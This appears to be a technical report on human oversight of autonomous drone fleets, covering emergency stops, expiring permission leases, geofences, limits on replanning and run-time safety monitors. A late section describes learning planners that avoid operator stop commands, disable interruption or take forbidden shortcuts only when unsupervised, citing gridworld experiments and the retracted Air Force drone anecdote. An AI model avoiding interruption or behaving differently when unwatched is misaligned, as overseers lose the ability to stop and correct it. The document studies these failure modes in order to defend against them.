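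A plain heartbeat from the ground wouldn't be enough for a check-in, because it would miss a downlink failure. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a challenge and response that tests both directions of the link. The robot issues a number, and the endpoint has to return it with every bit flipped. A wrong answer doesn't reset the timer. The calculation is trivial and offers no real protection against forgery, but an endpoint can answer correctly only if it has received the latest challenge. On a drone, this exchange would detect a downlink failure because the ground station can't answer a challenge it hasn't received.

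Extra endpoints let more people stop the robot, but also add ways to stop it by accident. If each of three endpoints is independently out of contact 1% of the time, at least one is out of contact about 3% of the time. A flying drone can use the same check-in as Spot, but needs a milder response when one is missed, because Spot is already standing on the ground.

### Permission that expires

An authority lease is a permission to act that runs out unless the operator's system renews it. The idea comes from distributed computing, where Gray and Cheriton (1989) used it in *Leases* to keep copies of files consistent. A workstation runs faster if it keeps a local copy of a file, but it must not keep using that copy after someone changes the original on the server. In their design, the server therefore grants the workstation a lease, meaning "specified rights over property for a limited period of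 time".

In the paper's example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a program. Five seconds later it can run its copy without checking with the server, but after ten seconds it must check first. If someone wants to install a new version in the meantime, the server asks each leaseholder for approval. If a leaseholder is unreachable, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change, without having to get a message through.

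The same logic can stop a drone without a link. The server could grant drone 12 a 30-second permission to inspect pylons 10 to 20 and renew it every second. To stop the drone, the server would withhold the next renewal. Gray and Cheriton describe a similar method for files that nearly every machine uses. Their server periodically broadcasts one extension covering all of these files, and when it needs to change one, it leaves that file out of the next broadcast. A fleet server could likewise broadcast one renewal for all its drones and leave out drone 12.

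Unlike a heartbeat, a lease can expire while the link still works, because the server can stop renewing it. In the power-line example, the screen freezes but the server keeps exchanging messages with every drone, so a heartbeat from the server would keep them working with nobody supervising. If the server instead renews leases only while the screen is live and the operator has recently confirmed their presence, the drones stop inspecting soon after supervision ends.

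However, a workstation without a lease can leave the file alone, while a drone has to keep flying. The lease should therefore cover the task, not the flight. When it expires, the drone needs something it can do without permission, such as hold its position, return or land.

### Do any drones use leases?

PX4 has two failsafe settings that resemble parts of a lease, both off by default. One requires authorisation from an external system before the motors start, and the other orders a return after a maximum flight time. The authorisation doesn't expire and the time limit can't be renewed in flight, so neither lets an operator withdraw permission by staying silent. The data-link timeout comes closest, but it depends on whether the connection is working, not on whether someone has decided to let the task continue.

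Some swarm designs instead keep drones working when commands stop arriving. *LAEI* (2026) describes a framework in which a "mothership" assigns goals to other drones. A drone that receives no new guidance falls back on its own software and keeps its last valid assignment, and the published algorithm sets no time limit on this. This suits a search that has to finish despite bad radio conditions, but it also means that losing communication never triggers a stop.

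Leases are better established on the ground. Under Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, a program that controls Spot must keep renewing its lease, or another program can take over. The lease determines which program may command the robot, but whether its motors may run depends on the stop endpoints. Tan, Wang and colleagues' *A Lease based Hybrid Design Pattern for Proper-Temporal-Embedding of Wireless CPS Interlocking* applies leases to wireless machines that must enter and leave risky states in a fixed order, even when messages fail. A drone fleet has a similar problem on the landing pad, which must be clear of people before a drone descends and stay clear until its propellers stop. If the pad's closure and the drone's landing permission both expire, the closure must expire last.

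*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), which applies leases to software agents, adds a rule that would matter for drones with several permissions. Each action must be valid under a single lease, never a combination of leases. Suppose drone 12 has one lease to fly at 10 metres along the line and another to cross a road at 60 metres. Without the rule, a planner could combine them and cross the road at 10 metres. The evidence for using leases in drone fleets still comes from these neighbouring fields rather than from flight trials.

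### How long should a lease last?

After its last renewal, a drone can continue its task for at most the length of its lease. With a 30-second lease, drone 12 would have flown no more than 600 metres before braking, so it would have stopped well short of the crane. With a 40-second lease, it would have reached the crane as the lease expired.

Shorter leases cause more needless stops. The table assumes the bursty link from the earlier calculation, with 10% of messages lost in bursts averaging three seconds. The server sends a renewal every second, and a lease expires when every renewal during its term is lost.

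| Lease length | Needless stops per hour across 20 drones | Distance flown before expiry at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 470 | 100 m |
| 10 s | 62 | 200 m |
| 20 s | 1.1 | 400 m |
| 30 s | 0.02 | 600 m |

The model leaves out hills and failed gateways, which cause longer outages than random bursts do, so it gives only limited support for a thirty-second permission. The server could also vary the length with the hazard, granting thirty seconds over empty fields and five seconds for crossing a road. Gray and Cheriton found that a ten-second lease on file copies cut checking traffic to a tenth of its level without leases, and that longer terms reduced it little further. That figure doesn't transfer to drones, because an expired file lease causes a short delay, while an expired flight permission interrupts a flight.

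Gray and Cheriton shorten the time a holder may use a lease to allow for message delay and clock error. If a 30-second lease can take 2 seconds to arrive and the clocks may disagree by half a second, the drone should treat the lease as expired 27.5 seconds after receiving it. Otherwise the drone could still be working along the line after the server has cleared a helicopter to fly there. A slow clock on the drone is dangerous because it extends the lease, whereas a fast one only makes the drone stop early. Gray and Cheriton consider clock failures much rarer than crashes or communication failures.

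### Two boundaries, one inside the other

A geofence is a software boundary that triggers an action when a drone reaches or crosses it. It works without a communication link as long as the drone knows its position. PX4's standard geofence acts after the drone has crossed it, so a fast drone set to hold will stop outside it. The development version of PX4 therefore adds a "contingency geofence" at a set distance inside the main one. When the drone reaches this inner boundary, it holds by default, but the user can set it to return or land instead. If it crosses the outer boundary, the typical action is flight termination.

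The arrangement follows SORA, a risk assessment that many countries use to approve complex drone operations. The planned flight stays inside the inner boundary, and the strip between the two gives a straying drone room to recover. To size that strip for a multicopter, PX4 starts with the stopping distance and tells users to allow extra for delays and other errors. With a speed *v*, a reaction delay *t* and a braking rate *a*, the margin is

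*v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

At 12 metres per second, a drone with a 2-second delay covers 24 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 3 metres per second squared takes another 24 metres, so the margin has to be at least 48 metres. If a tailwind reduces the deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, braking takes 36 metres instead of 24, which raises the margin to 60 metres. Adding 5 metres for position error brings it to 65 metres.

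Speed has a large effect on the margin because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At the power-line fleet's 20 metres per second, the basic margin is 107 metres. In a permitted corridor 150 metres wide, a drone flying at 12 metres per second needs a 48-metre margin on each side, which leaves a strip 54 metres wide down the middle. At 20 metres per second, the margins overlap and leave no room to fly. PX4 doesn't check for this mistake, and the drone would breach the inner boundary everywhere in the corridor. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in flight, so its margin has to be at least the radius of its holding circle.

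The outer boundary also needs empty ground beyond it. A drone that loses power at a height of 60 metres while flying at 12 metres per second falls for about 3.5 seconds and lands about 42 metres farther on, ignoring air resistance. A parachute slows the fall but lets the wind carry the drone.

A user can easily believe that both boundaries are active when neither is. The inner margin defaults to zero, which turns the inner boundary off. PX4 also disables termination by default, so choosing "terminate" as the outer action has no effect until the user changes a separate setting. The inner boundary doesn't apply to altitude. PX4 doesn't check alternative landing sites against the inner boundary, so a drone that flies to a site inside the margin triggers the boundary's action on the way.

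A geofence works only when the drone has a usable position. *SwarmNxt* (2026), an open-source platform for research swarms, therefore gives each drone a safety node that commands a landing if the drone leaves its safe zone or if the uncertainty in its position grows too large.

### Choosing the mildest stop that works

An operator who wants the drones to stop rarely wants them all to fall out of the sky. A useful stop system offers several grades, which the operator can apply to one drone, a group or the whole fleet:

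| Stop | What it does | For one drone | For the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze new tasks | The drone finishes its pylon and accepts no other | It is soon free | The job winds down without sudden manoeuvres |
| Hold | The drone stays in place or circles | It avoids an obstacle ahead | All twenty use up their batteries waiting |
| Land | The drone descends nearby | One patch of ground must be clear | Twenty patches must be clear |
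| Terminate | The drone cuts power or opens a parachute | One aircraft comes down | Twenty aircraft come down |

A group should contain the drones that share a hazard. If a helicopter approaches pylons 10 to 20, the operator can hold the five drones working there while the other fifteen carry on. Groups defined by area also suit stored rules, because each drone can tell from its position whether it belongs. A list of names would go out of date as drones move along the line.

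Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* gives an example of a staged response to lost contact. The Spot robot records an event after 10 seconds without a check-in, starts returning after 15, shuts off its motors after 25 and turns itself off after 60. A drone with these settings would fall ten seconds into its flight home. A drone could instead start no new tasks after 10 seconds, hold its position after 30 and fly home when its battery falls to the level needed for the trip. Lost contact alone is a poor reason to terminate a flight, since a drone that has lost only its radio can still land.

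Landing isn't always easy to automate either. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has a "safe contingent landing" for bad weather, obstacles and multiple system failures. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* explains that the drone switches to vertical flight and scans for a clear landing spot. It landed this way in Waco, Texas, in November 2025 after clipping an internet cable, with no reported injuries. In an earlier test at Pendleton, Oregon, in February 2025, Amazon staff deliberately put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30 as it hovered. The test ended in a collision that substantially damaged the aircraft, according to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States.

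If the whole fleet must return home, the drones need a plan they can follow without negotiating with each other. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) assigns each drone an altitude corridor in advance, based on its ID. This is the layering described earlier, and it has the same space limits.

Cutting every motor at once can be the most dangerous option. Each drone loses its ability to avoid people, and the same action is applied over twenty different places, which may include a field, a road and a school. It is also almost impossible to reverse. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* on a December 2024 light show in Orlando, Florida, shows the possible harm, although nobody had ordered a stop there. Several small drones lost control and descended rapidly, and one hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious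 injuries.

A fleet-wide motor cut could still be right if the drones were heading for a crowd and no milder command worked. The operator's console should therefore offer one, but make it much harder to reach than a fleet-wide hold. Any drone with a working parachute should open it when its motors are cut.

### Did they all stop?

If a stop command reaches only nineteen of twenty drones, the operator needs to know which one is still flying. Each drone should acknowledge the command when it arrives and send a second message with its position once it has stopped, because the acknowledgment only shows that the command was received.

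Suppose every message has a 90% chance of arriving in either direction, and the server sends the stop command three times to all twenty drones. If losses are independent, the chance that at least one drone misses all three copies is 2%. The chance that at least one drone fails to confirm is higher, at 13%, because acknowledgements can be lost too. An unconfirmed drone has probably stopped, because only about one in seven unconfirmed drones never received the command.

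If the server sends the three copies a second apart over the bursty link, they are often lost in the same gap, and the chance that at least one drone misses all three rises to about 60%. The server should keep sending the stop command, with pauses, until each drone confirms or the operator cancels. Repeating the command must be harmless, so it cannot toggle between stop and resume.

The operator has to treat a drone that never confirms it has stopped as though it is still moving. At 20 metres per second, it could be anywhere within 600 metres of its last known position after half a minute. Software can hide this problem. The fail-operational framework, for example, removes a drone from the active roster when its heartbeat times out. The rest of the swarm can then plan without it, but it may still be in the other drones' way. Removing it also doesn't prove that another drone can safely take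 over its pylons.

Leases help because the operator doesn't need a reply from the drone. Once the server has stopped renewing drone 12's lease and the full term plus the allowance for clock error has passed, the operator can infer that the drone has left its task. Gray and Cheriton describe this as the ability "to draw conclusions after a passage of time". The inference depends on the drone's clock and software working correctly, so the operator should still keep people away until someone has located the drone.

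### A stop at the wrong moment

An emergency stop can fail to act when it should, or act when it shouldn't. On an aircraft, the second error can be just as destructive as the first, though designers tend to worry about the first. Suppose a fleet needs termination once in 100,000 flight hours, and its trigger fires wrongly once in 10,000. For every real emergency, ten healthy drones would fall. A wrongly triggered hold uses only a little battery. Mild stops can therefore have sensitive triggers, but a stop that cuts the motors should require much stronger evidence.

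Two Amazon MK30 drones crashed during tests at Pendleton on 16 December 2024 after their motors cut out in flight. According to *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, the first was preparing to land at 217 feet (66 metres) when it shut off its six propellers. The second did the same at 183 feet, four minutes later. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from 66 metres reaches the ground in 3.7 seconds at about 130 kilometres per hour, so even an operator with a perfect link would have had almost no time to intervene.

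The NTSB lists the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power in flight, according to the copy of its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. DroneDJ (2025) quotes an NTSB statement that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down". The onboard software therefore shut off the motors under a normal landing rule, not as an emergency stop. The danger is the same, because the software cut the power on false information and nobody had to approve it.

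It is less clear whether rain contributed. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made the lidar, a laser sensor that measures height, more prone to errors in rain. FLYING reported that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. Either way, two aircraft with the same software failed within minutes, so a backup drone running that software would not have been a safeguard.

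Bloomberg's sources also said that the MK30 lacked the squat switches used on the earlier MK27, which are metal prongs that push in when the drone touches the ground. The MK27 had two of these switches and a lidar, and it accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that the old system would have prevented the accident. The company said it had found other ways to replicate the switches and now combined several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading couldn't cause a crash.

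The value of such a vote depends on how it combines the sensors. Suppose each sensor wrongly reports a landing on one flight in 1,000 and misses one real landing in 100, independently of the others:

| Rule for cutting the motors | Wrong cuts in the air | Missed landings |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Two of three sensors | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 3,400 |

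For landing detection, requiring both sensors to agree is better than accepting either one, because cutting the motors by mistake in flight destroys the aircraft, while missing a landing leaves the propellers turning on the ground. Requiring two of three sensors to agree gives most of the same protection and misses far fewer landings. These benefits depend on the sensors failing independently, and a shared software fault can make them fail together.

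A 2019 crash shows the danger of accepting either signal alone. A prototype air taxi from Aurora Flight Sciences was flying without passengers at Manassas, Virginia. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, its autopilot switched to ground mode if the squat switches closed or if it detected a spike in acceleration. The test team had noticed data dropouts and abnormal motor speeds, so the pilot ordered an automatic landing as a precaution. During the descent, vibration exceeded the acceleration threshold, the autopilot treated it as a touchdown, and all eight lift motors went to idle. The aircraft had a radar altimeter, but the landing logic didn't use it in this configuration.

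PX4 guards against a mistaken shutdown during autonomous flight by ignoring its ordinary disarm switch until it detects a landing. A false landing detection would remove that protection. PX4 can also terminate the flight and open a parachute if a multicopter drops too far below its reference altitude, but after a false landing detection it may no longer be checking for a fall. An external trigger with its own sensors and connection to the parachute would not depend on PX4's landing detector.

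## What may the fleet replan without asking a human?

A lease limits how long drone 12 may continue its task while the gateway is down, but not how far the drone may change that task. Suppose the drone reaches pylon 14 and finds scaffolding around it. The software could steer around the scaffolding, leave the pylon until later, reassign the pylon to drone 13, or add an inspection of the scaffolding to the job. An operator might approve the detour in advance but want to decide personally whether to add the inspection.

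Any permission to replan without asking a human has to specify the kind of change the automation may make. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* describes an early test system with separate levels of autonomy for allocating tasks, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of swarms in emergency response, lists questions that any such system has to settle, including who sets the thresholds and whether there is a limit to what the system may take over.

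### From a swerve to a new goal

The table ranks seven changes by their usual consequences. The ranking is a synthesis, not a published standard.

| Change | What the operator approves beforehand | When the permission expires |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid an obstacle | Minimum clearances and the airspace the drone may use | It lasts for the whole flight |
| Change the route | A corridor, a latest arrival time and a battery reserve | The drone keeps to its last approved route |
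| Reorder tasks | Which tasks may move, and their deadlines | The current order stands |
| Swap tasks between drones | The drones and task types, the payload each task needs and the energy each drone must keep | Each drone keeps the tasks it holds |
| Change a drone's role | The roles, which drones may fill them and for how long | The drone gives up any power over other drones |
| Add a task | Task types, area, payload, a maximum number and an energy budget | The drone starts no more added tasks and saves its findings for the operator |
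| Change the goal | Nothing in advance, because a person decides each time | The old goal stands until its own lease ends |

Part of this order comes from *Low-Altitude Agentic Networks* (Chong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which gives each task a machine-readable contract stating the intended outcome and the limits on time, reliability, resources and safety. If a drone can no longer meet the contract, the software first tries a new communication path, a relay, a different drone or a different position. It redesigns the sequence of work only if all of these fail, and the mission's objective stays the same.

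In one simulation, a building blocked the path of a drone that was tracking a target. Local replanning restored tracking after a median of 4.9 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for a central controller that replanned everything. Both methods completed the mission in all 50 runs, so the result supports local replanning mainly as a way to save time.

The software should measure every route change against the route the operator approved, because small permitted changes can add up to a large one. If each change may move the path 50 metres from its present line, ten changes can move it 500 metres. Repeated reordering can also drop a task without permission, for example if the planner keeps moving pylon 14 to the end of the list until the battery runs out. The operator therefore needs to set deadlines.

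Choosing a suitable swap is hard even though it affects only two drones, and a change of role can affect many more. In *RALLY* (2025), a language model on each drone chooses the drone's role as commander, coordinator or executor. The instructions tell executors always to follow and commanders to be firm in their opinions, so a bad choice by one commander can spread to every drone that follows it.

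Added tasks can multiply. If a fleet starts with 100 inspections and each inspection, original or added, leads to an average of 0.3 more, the expected total is 100 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 143. At an average of 0.8, the expected total is 500, and at 1 or above it grows without limit. A cap on the number of added tasks prevents unlimited growth. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026), a design for search and rescue, also labels each task by whether it came from the operator or the swarm. With those labels, drones could drop their own additions when the permission expires and keep the operator's tasks.

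Some decisions need a person even when the robot could physically carry on. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of robots, a robot that needs an expert to choose a measurement location suspends its mission planning until the expert answers. A drone's battery limits how long it can wait, so it needs a stored default answer to each question it may ask, in case nobody replies.

### Silence must not widen authority

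That stored answer should follow one principle: losing contact must never let a drone do something that it would have had to ask about a moment earlier. Let *A*(*t*) be the set of actions a drone may take without asking at time *t*, and let contact end at time *t*₀. Then, for as long as the silence lasts,

*A*(*t*) ⊆ *A*(*t*₀)

The set may shrink as leases run out, but it may not grow.

A drone that flies home after losing its link follows this rule if the operator's plan allows every drone to go home or land safely at any time, in or out of contact. Those actions then already belong to *A*(*t*₀), so the drone needs no new order to leave its pylon.

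Approval by default is harder to reconcile with the rule. If the software announces each task swap and goes ahead unless the operator objects within ten seconds, every swap goes through when the link is down, because no objection can arrive. To prevent this, the ten seconds should start only after the control station confirms that someone is at a live screen showing the proposal.

An operator could also write an explicit exception, such as "swap tasks without asking if contact is lost for a minute". A person has approved this in advance, and it can be sensible. Suppose that in a mountain rescue, asking about a swap takes 10 seconds when the link works, and waiting for a lost link to return takes 10 minutes. If one unchecked swap in 20 is a mistake that wastes 20 minutes, an unchecked swap wastes one minute on average. With these numbers, the drones should ask about swaps while the link works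 and swap without asking when it is down, which the principle forbids.

The operator can avoid most of the lost time by always allowing these swaps. Compared with asking first, the fleet loses 50 seconds per swap while the link works but saves nine minutes per swap when it doesn't. The operator can still override a bad swap while in contact.

One good reason to accept that small loss is that, under the exception, anyone with a jammer can expand the drones' powers by cutting the link. A planner that scores better with those powers can also raise its score by flying into a radio shadow. The principle is therefore a sound default, and exceptions are easiest to defend where mistakes do little harm and nobody benefits from cutting the link.

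### When drones cannot afford to wait

Even so, a fleet that can only wait may not complete its mission. *Autonomous Multi UAV Reconnaissance in a Complex Environment*, a University of Michigan project description, calls it unrealistic to assume that drones will stay connected for a whole mission, and notes that failures force them to replan. If search drones are out of contact 60% of the time and stop searching whenever they lose contact, an hour of searching takes two and a half hours. Few multicopters could fly that long, and an injured person may not survive the delay.

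Military aircraft face the same problem when an enemy jams them. Air & Space Forces Magazine writes that a remotely piloted aircraft without its data link will "go stupid". It may fly a triangular pattern until it nearly reaches minimum fuel and then return to base, having achieved nothing.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) aimed to let one person supervise a group of aircraft that had previously needed several operators each, through a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). According to DARPA's *CODE* programme page, the aircraft would recommend coordinated actions to a mission supervisor, who would approve or reject them and direct any changes to the mission.

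DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports a three-week test series at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A human commander gave them objectives and supervised at first. When communications degraded or failed, the aircraft "retained mission plan intent" and continued without live human direction. Without satellite navigation, they searched for and engaged planned and unexpected targets protected by a simulated air defence system.

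Intelligence Community News' *DARPA tests CODE program for collaborative autonomous systems* describes a final demonstration in February 2019, in which six Tigershark drones flew with up to 14 virtual aircraft and met their objectives with communications offline. DARPA then handed the software to the US Navy. DARPA (2019) quotes a Navy official who offered it to the rest of the Defense Department.

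These flights are good evidence that aircraft can coordinate while jammed. They are weaker evidence for relaxing the limits on what aircraft may decide, because DARPA's 2018 announcement gives no success rate, no count of wrong decisions and no comparison with a stricter fleet. It also doesn't specify which responses to unexpected targets the commander had approved beforehand. If the commander had allowed them with or without a link, CODE followed the principle. If they needed approval only while the link worked, it didn't. (Whether anyone may approve an attack that far in advance is a question for weapons rules.)

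The search example shows that the principle allows more than waiting. Before takeoff, an operator can assign a whole valley and permit the drones to change routes and swap search areas within it. The drones can then keep searching during an outage without gaining any authority. They must wait, or do something else already permitted, only when they meet a situation that nobody provided for. A jammer also achieves least against a fleet whose permissions stay the same when the link fails.

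### Keeping the last assignment

In *LAEI*, a coordinating aircraft called the mothership sends the drones parameters that include a speed limit, a safety margin and a weight for avoiding collisions. It normally adjusts these to suit congestion and the quality of communication. When contact with the mothership is lost, the drones keep their last assignment and the last parameters it sent, so a drone may fly into a crowded area with a speed limit that suited an empty one.

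The published tests concentrate on other parts of the design. Park, Jung and Kim, who developed LAEI at Korea University, simulated five drones and eight fixed obstacles in a two-dimensional space. The drones finished in 84 time steps, compared with 100 for similar learning software without a supervisor. They had no collisions, but neither did four of the five comparison methods, so this result is little evidence of LAEI's particular merits. When the team removed one drone and recalculated the goals of the other four, coverage rose from 83.12% to 85.76%.

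The team also ran the software on a small onboard computer and in a more realistic simulator with models of PX4 drones, one of which was assumed to be damaged. None of the reported results measures what happens when the mothership stops communicating, and the software has not flown on a real drone. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully modelled degraded communication.

The fallback could also conflict with LAEI's own recovery method. The mothership can treat missing heartbeats as a sign that a drone has failed and reassign its task to others. If the drone has lost only its radio, it keeps its last assignment and may arrive at the same place as its replacement. A missed message during an ordinary swap has a similar effect. If the mothership tells drones 7 and 8 to swap destinations but only drone 7 receives the message, both head for drone 8's original destination and no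 drone goes to drone 7's.

LAEI satisfies the principle that silence must not widen authority, because the drones gain no new tasks or powers. The risk is that their assignment and parameters have no time limit. If these expired, the drones could switch to a conservative speed and margin and then return home.

### A planner proposes and a monitor checks

Permissions restrain a planner only if something enforces them. Run-time assurance enforces them without requiring anyone to trust the planner. The planner proposes an action, a separate safety monitor checks it, and a simple controller takes over if the action would break a limit.

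Engineers call this the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while it was running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller only needs a verified way to keep the system safe or make it safe again. On drone 12, the planner might use a neural network to choose the order of pylons, while the simple controller could only brake, hold and fly home.

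The monitor has to intervene while the backup can still succeed. With the earlier figures for delay and braking, a drone flying at 12 metres per second needs 48 metres to stop. Suppose the monitor checks the planner's command once a second, and the crane is 70 metres ahead. Another second of flight would leave 58 metres, so the monitor accepts the command. At the next check, 58 metres from the crane, another second would leave only 46, so the monitor switches to the backup and the drone stops 10 metres short of the crane.

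The ASTM International standard F3269-17 applies run-time assurance to drones with complex functions. Later designs put the run-time monitor on separate hardware so that an operating system crash can't disable it, and the Mälardalen University framework in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* extends this to swarms. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Swarming* (2025) similarly concludes from industry practice that if the mission computer uses AI that can behave unpredictably, the autopilot must be able to bypass it.

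Every drone in a fleet usually carries the same monitor, so one software fault could undermine the check on all twenty, much as a shared update affected both Amazon drones. *GURU* cites the established defence in nuclear plants, a mix of different designs.

A monitor also checks only the limits someone gave it. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this by feeding faulty mission commands to a simulated car. The commands made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its remaining fuel budget, often without any danger of a collision. Each method faced 108 runs:

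| Monitor | Share of missions completed | Mission faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety | 44% | 0% |
| Monitor of the mission's current state | 44% | 41% |
| Monitor that predicts driving safety and mission progress | 73% | 59% |

The Simplex monitor responded to driving hazards but had no information about checkpoints or restricted areas. The third monitor detected many of the faults but saved no missions on average, because it often reacted after the mission had become difficult or impossible to complete. Prediction helped, although more than a quarter of missions still failed. These results come from simulated cars, but the difference between driving safely and completing the mission should apply to drones too, since a drone can fly safely past the pylon it was supposed to inspect.

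Even a mission monitor can't check whether the mission itself is right. If someone uploads the wrong list of pylons, drone 12 can inspect every one of them on a safe, efficient route, and the monitor will approve each step. A planner that has the drone photograph gardens beside the power line may also stay inside every boundary. The operator can forbid this with a rule about where the camera may point, but only if they anticipate the misuse.

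### Why a planner may score better out of contact

Some planners learn by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. If the designer rewards only completed missions, an operator's stop command prevents the planner from earning that reward, so it may learn to avoid places where it can receive stop commands.

Suppose a drone can follow a ridge with good reception or a valley without any. A completed flight scores 100 points on the ridge and 90 in the valley, which takes longer. The operator stops one ridge flight in five, and a stopped flight scores nothing, so the ridge averages 80 points, less than the valley. The software can learn to prefer the valley without any goal of escaping control, as long as its training includes the stops and its choice of route affects whether they arrive.

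A well-known story about this incentive describes a thought experiment, not a real test. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton described a drone trained to destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final approval. According to PolitiFact, Hamilton said the drone attacked its operator for refusing permission and, after being trained not to do that, destroyed the communication tower the operator used. The society later added a correction from Hamilton saying he "mis-spoke", which is reproduced in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. An Air Force spokesperson told The War Zone, in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*, that the service had run no such simulation. The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave, but the attack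 on the tower illustrates the incentive, because a refusal can reduce a planner's reward only if it reaches the planner.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) analyses the problem mathematically, using the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside before it earns the reward. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes brought in.

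Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as part of the task. A learning method is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though none will happen again. Whether this works depends on how the method estimates the value of an action. Two standard methods use these estimates:

- Q-learning: reward now + *γ* × value of the best next action
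- Sarsa: reward now + *γ* × value of the next action actually taken

Here *γ* is a discount on future rewards. In the ridge example, *γ* is 1 and the next action is either to carry on, worth 100, or to hold on the operator's orders, worth 0. Q-learning always uses 100, the value of the best next action, so it rates the ridge higher. Sarsa averages in the forced holds, gets 80 and rates the valley higher. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, including enough exploration of every option. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its estimate uses the action it would have chosen without the interruption. They leave open whether all methods, including those that search directly for a good policy, can be fixed as easily.

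*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two learning programs in small grid worlds. In one world, the direct route crossed a cell where the program had a 50% chance of being halted for the rest of the run. A longer route passed a button that disabled the interruption. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, but only after a small change made it learn from the action it was forced to take instead of the one it had proposed.

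Another of these worlds resembles a lost link even more closely. A program lost 30 points for taking a shortcut when a supervisor was present but nothing when the supervisor was absent, and it could observe whether the supervisor was there. Both programs learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. Ordinary training can therefore produce this weakness without any unusual intelligence, but Leike and colleagues designed the worlds to expose it, so the result doesn't show how often it would occur in a drone.

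Fleets that learn together are harder to analyse, because interruptions can change the joint policy the agents learn, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out. LAEI trains its drones with a multi-agent method from the same broad family as A2C. The reward covers progress, reaching the goal, collisions and safe spacing, but not staying in contact. No reports describe LAEI drones avoiding the mothership, and the published training procedure includes no stop commands for them to avoid. Whether the drones learn to avoid st
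 commands would matter if someone added them and kept training.

A lease removes much of the incentive. If the valley takes 60 seconds to cross and the lease lasts 30, the drone has to stop its task halfway, and the valley route adds nothing to the planner's score. The safety monitor must enforce the lease, because a planner that could extend its own lease would score higher by doing so. A rescue fleet with a 20-minute lease loses this protection, since a drone can finish the crossing before the lease expires. Its designer can instead score a stopped flight in training by simulating how it would have continued, so that stopping doesn't lower the planner's score. The designer can also apply penalties from the flight log after landing, whether or not anyone was watching the flight.

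## Which drones may be given new tasks, and which must be left alone?

A planner that is allowed to swap tasks between drones must still rule out unsuitable drones before it compares the rest. Suppose drone 12 loses contact with pylons 14 to 16 still on its list. Drone 13 is the closest, but its battery is low. Drone 9 has a full battery but no thermal camera, which pylon 15 requires. Drone 11 has both, but the operator has ordered it to hold while a helicopter passes. The planner must also keep the other drones clear of drone 12, which may still be circling pylon 14 with a broken radio.

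### Eight tests before a new task

The table combines rules from published designs with a synthesis of what leases, holds and failsafes require. The last column separates the two.

| Test | A drone fails if | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable now | Messages fail in either direction | Partly published: several designs drop a drone after missed heartbeats |
| Recent state known | Its last position or battery report is too old for the task | Synthesis |
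| Healthy | It has a fault that affects the task | Published |
| Enough energy | It cannot finish, fly home and keep its margin | Partly published |
| Right equipment | It lacks the sensor or payload | Published |
| Authorised | Its permissions don't cover the area and type of task | Synthesis |
| No human hold | The operator has ordered it to wait | Synthesis |
| No active failsafe | It is already returning, landing or descending | Synthesis, and one published design does the opposite |

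A drone should have to pass all eight checks. Many planners instead combine everything into a single score, so a strength in one area can offset a weakness in another. Drone 11 could then be assigned pylon 14 because it is only 50 metres away, and fly off despite the operator's hold. A score is useful for choosing among the drones that passed.

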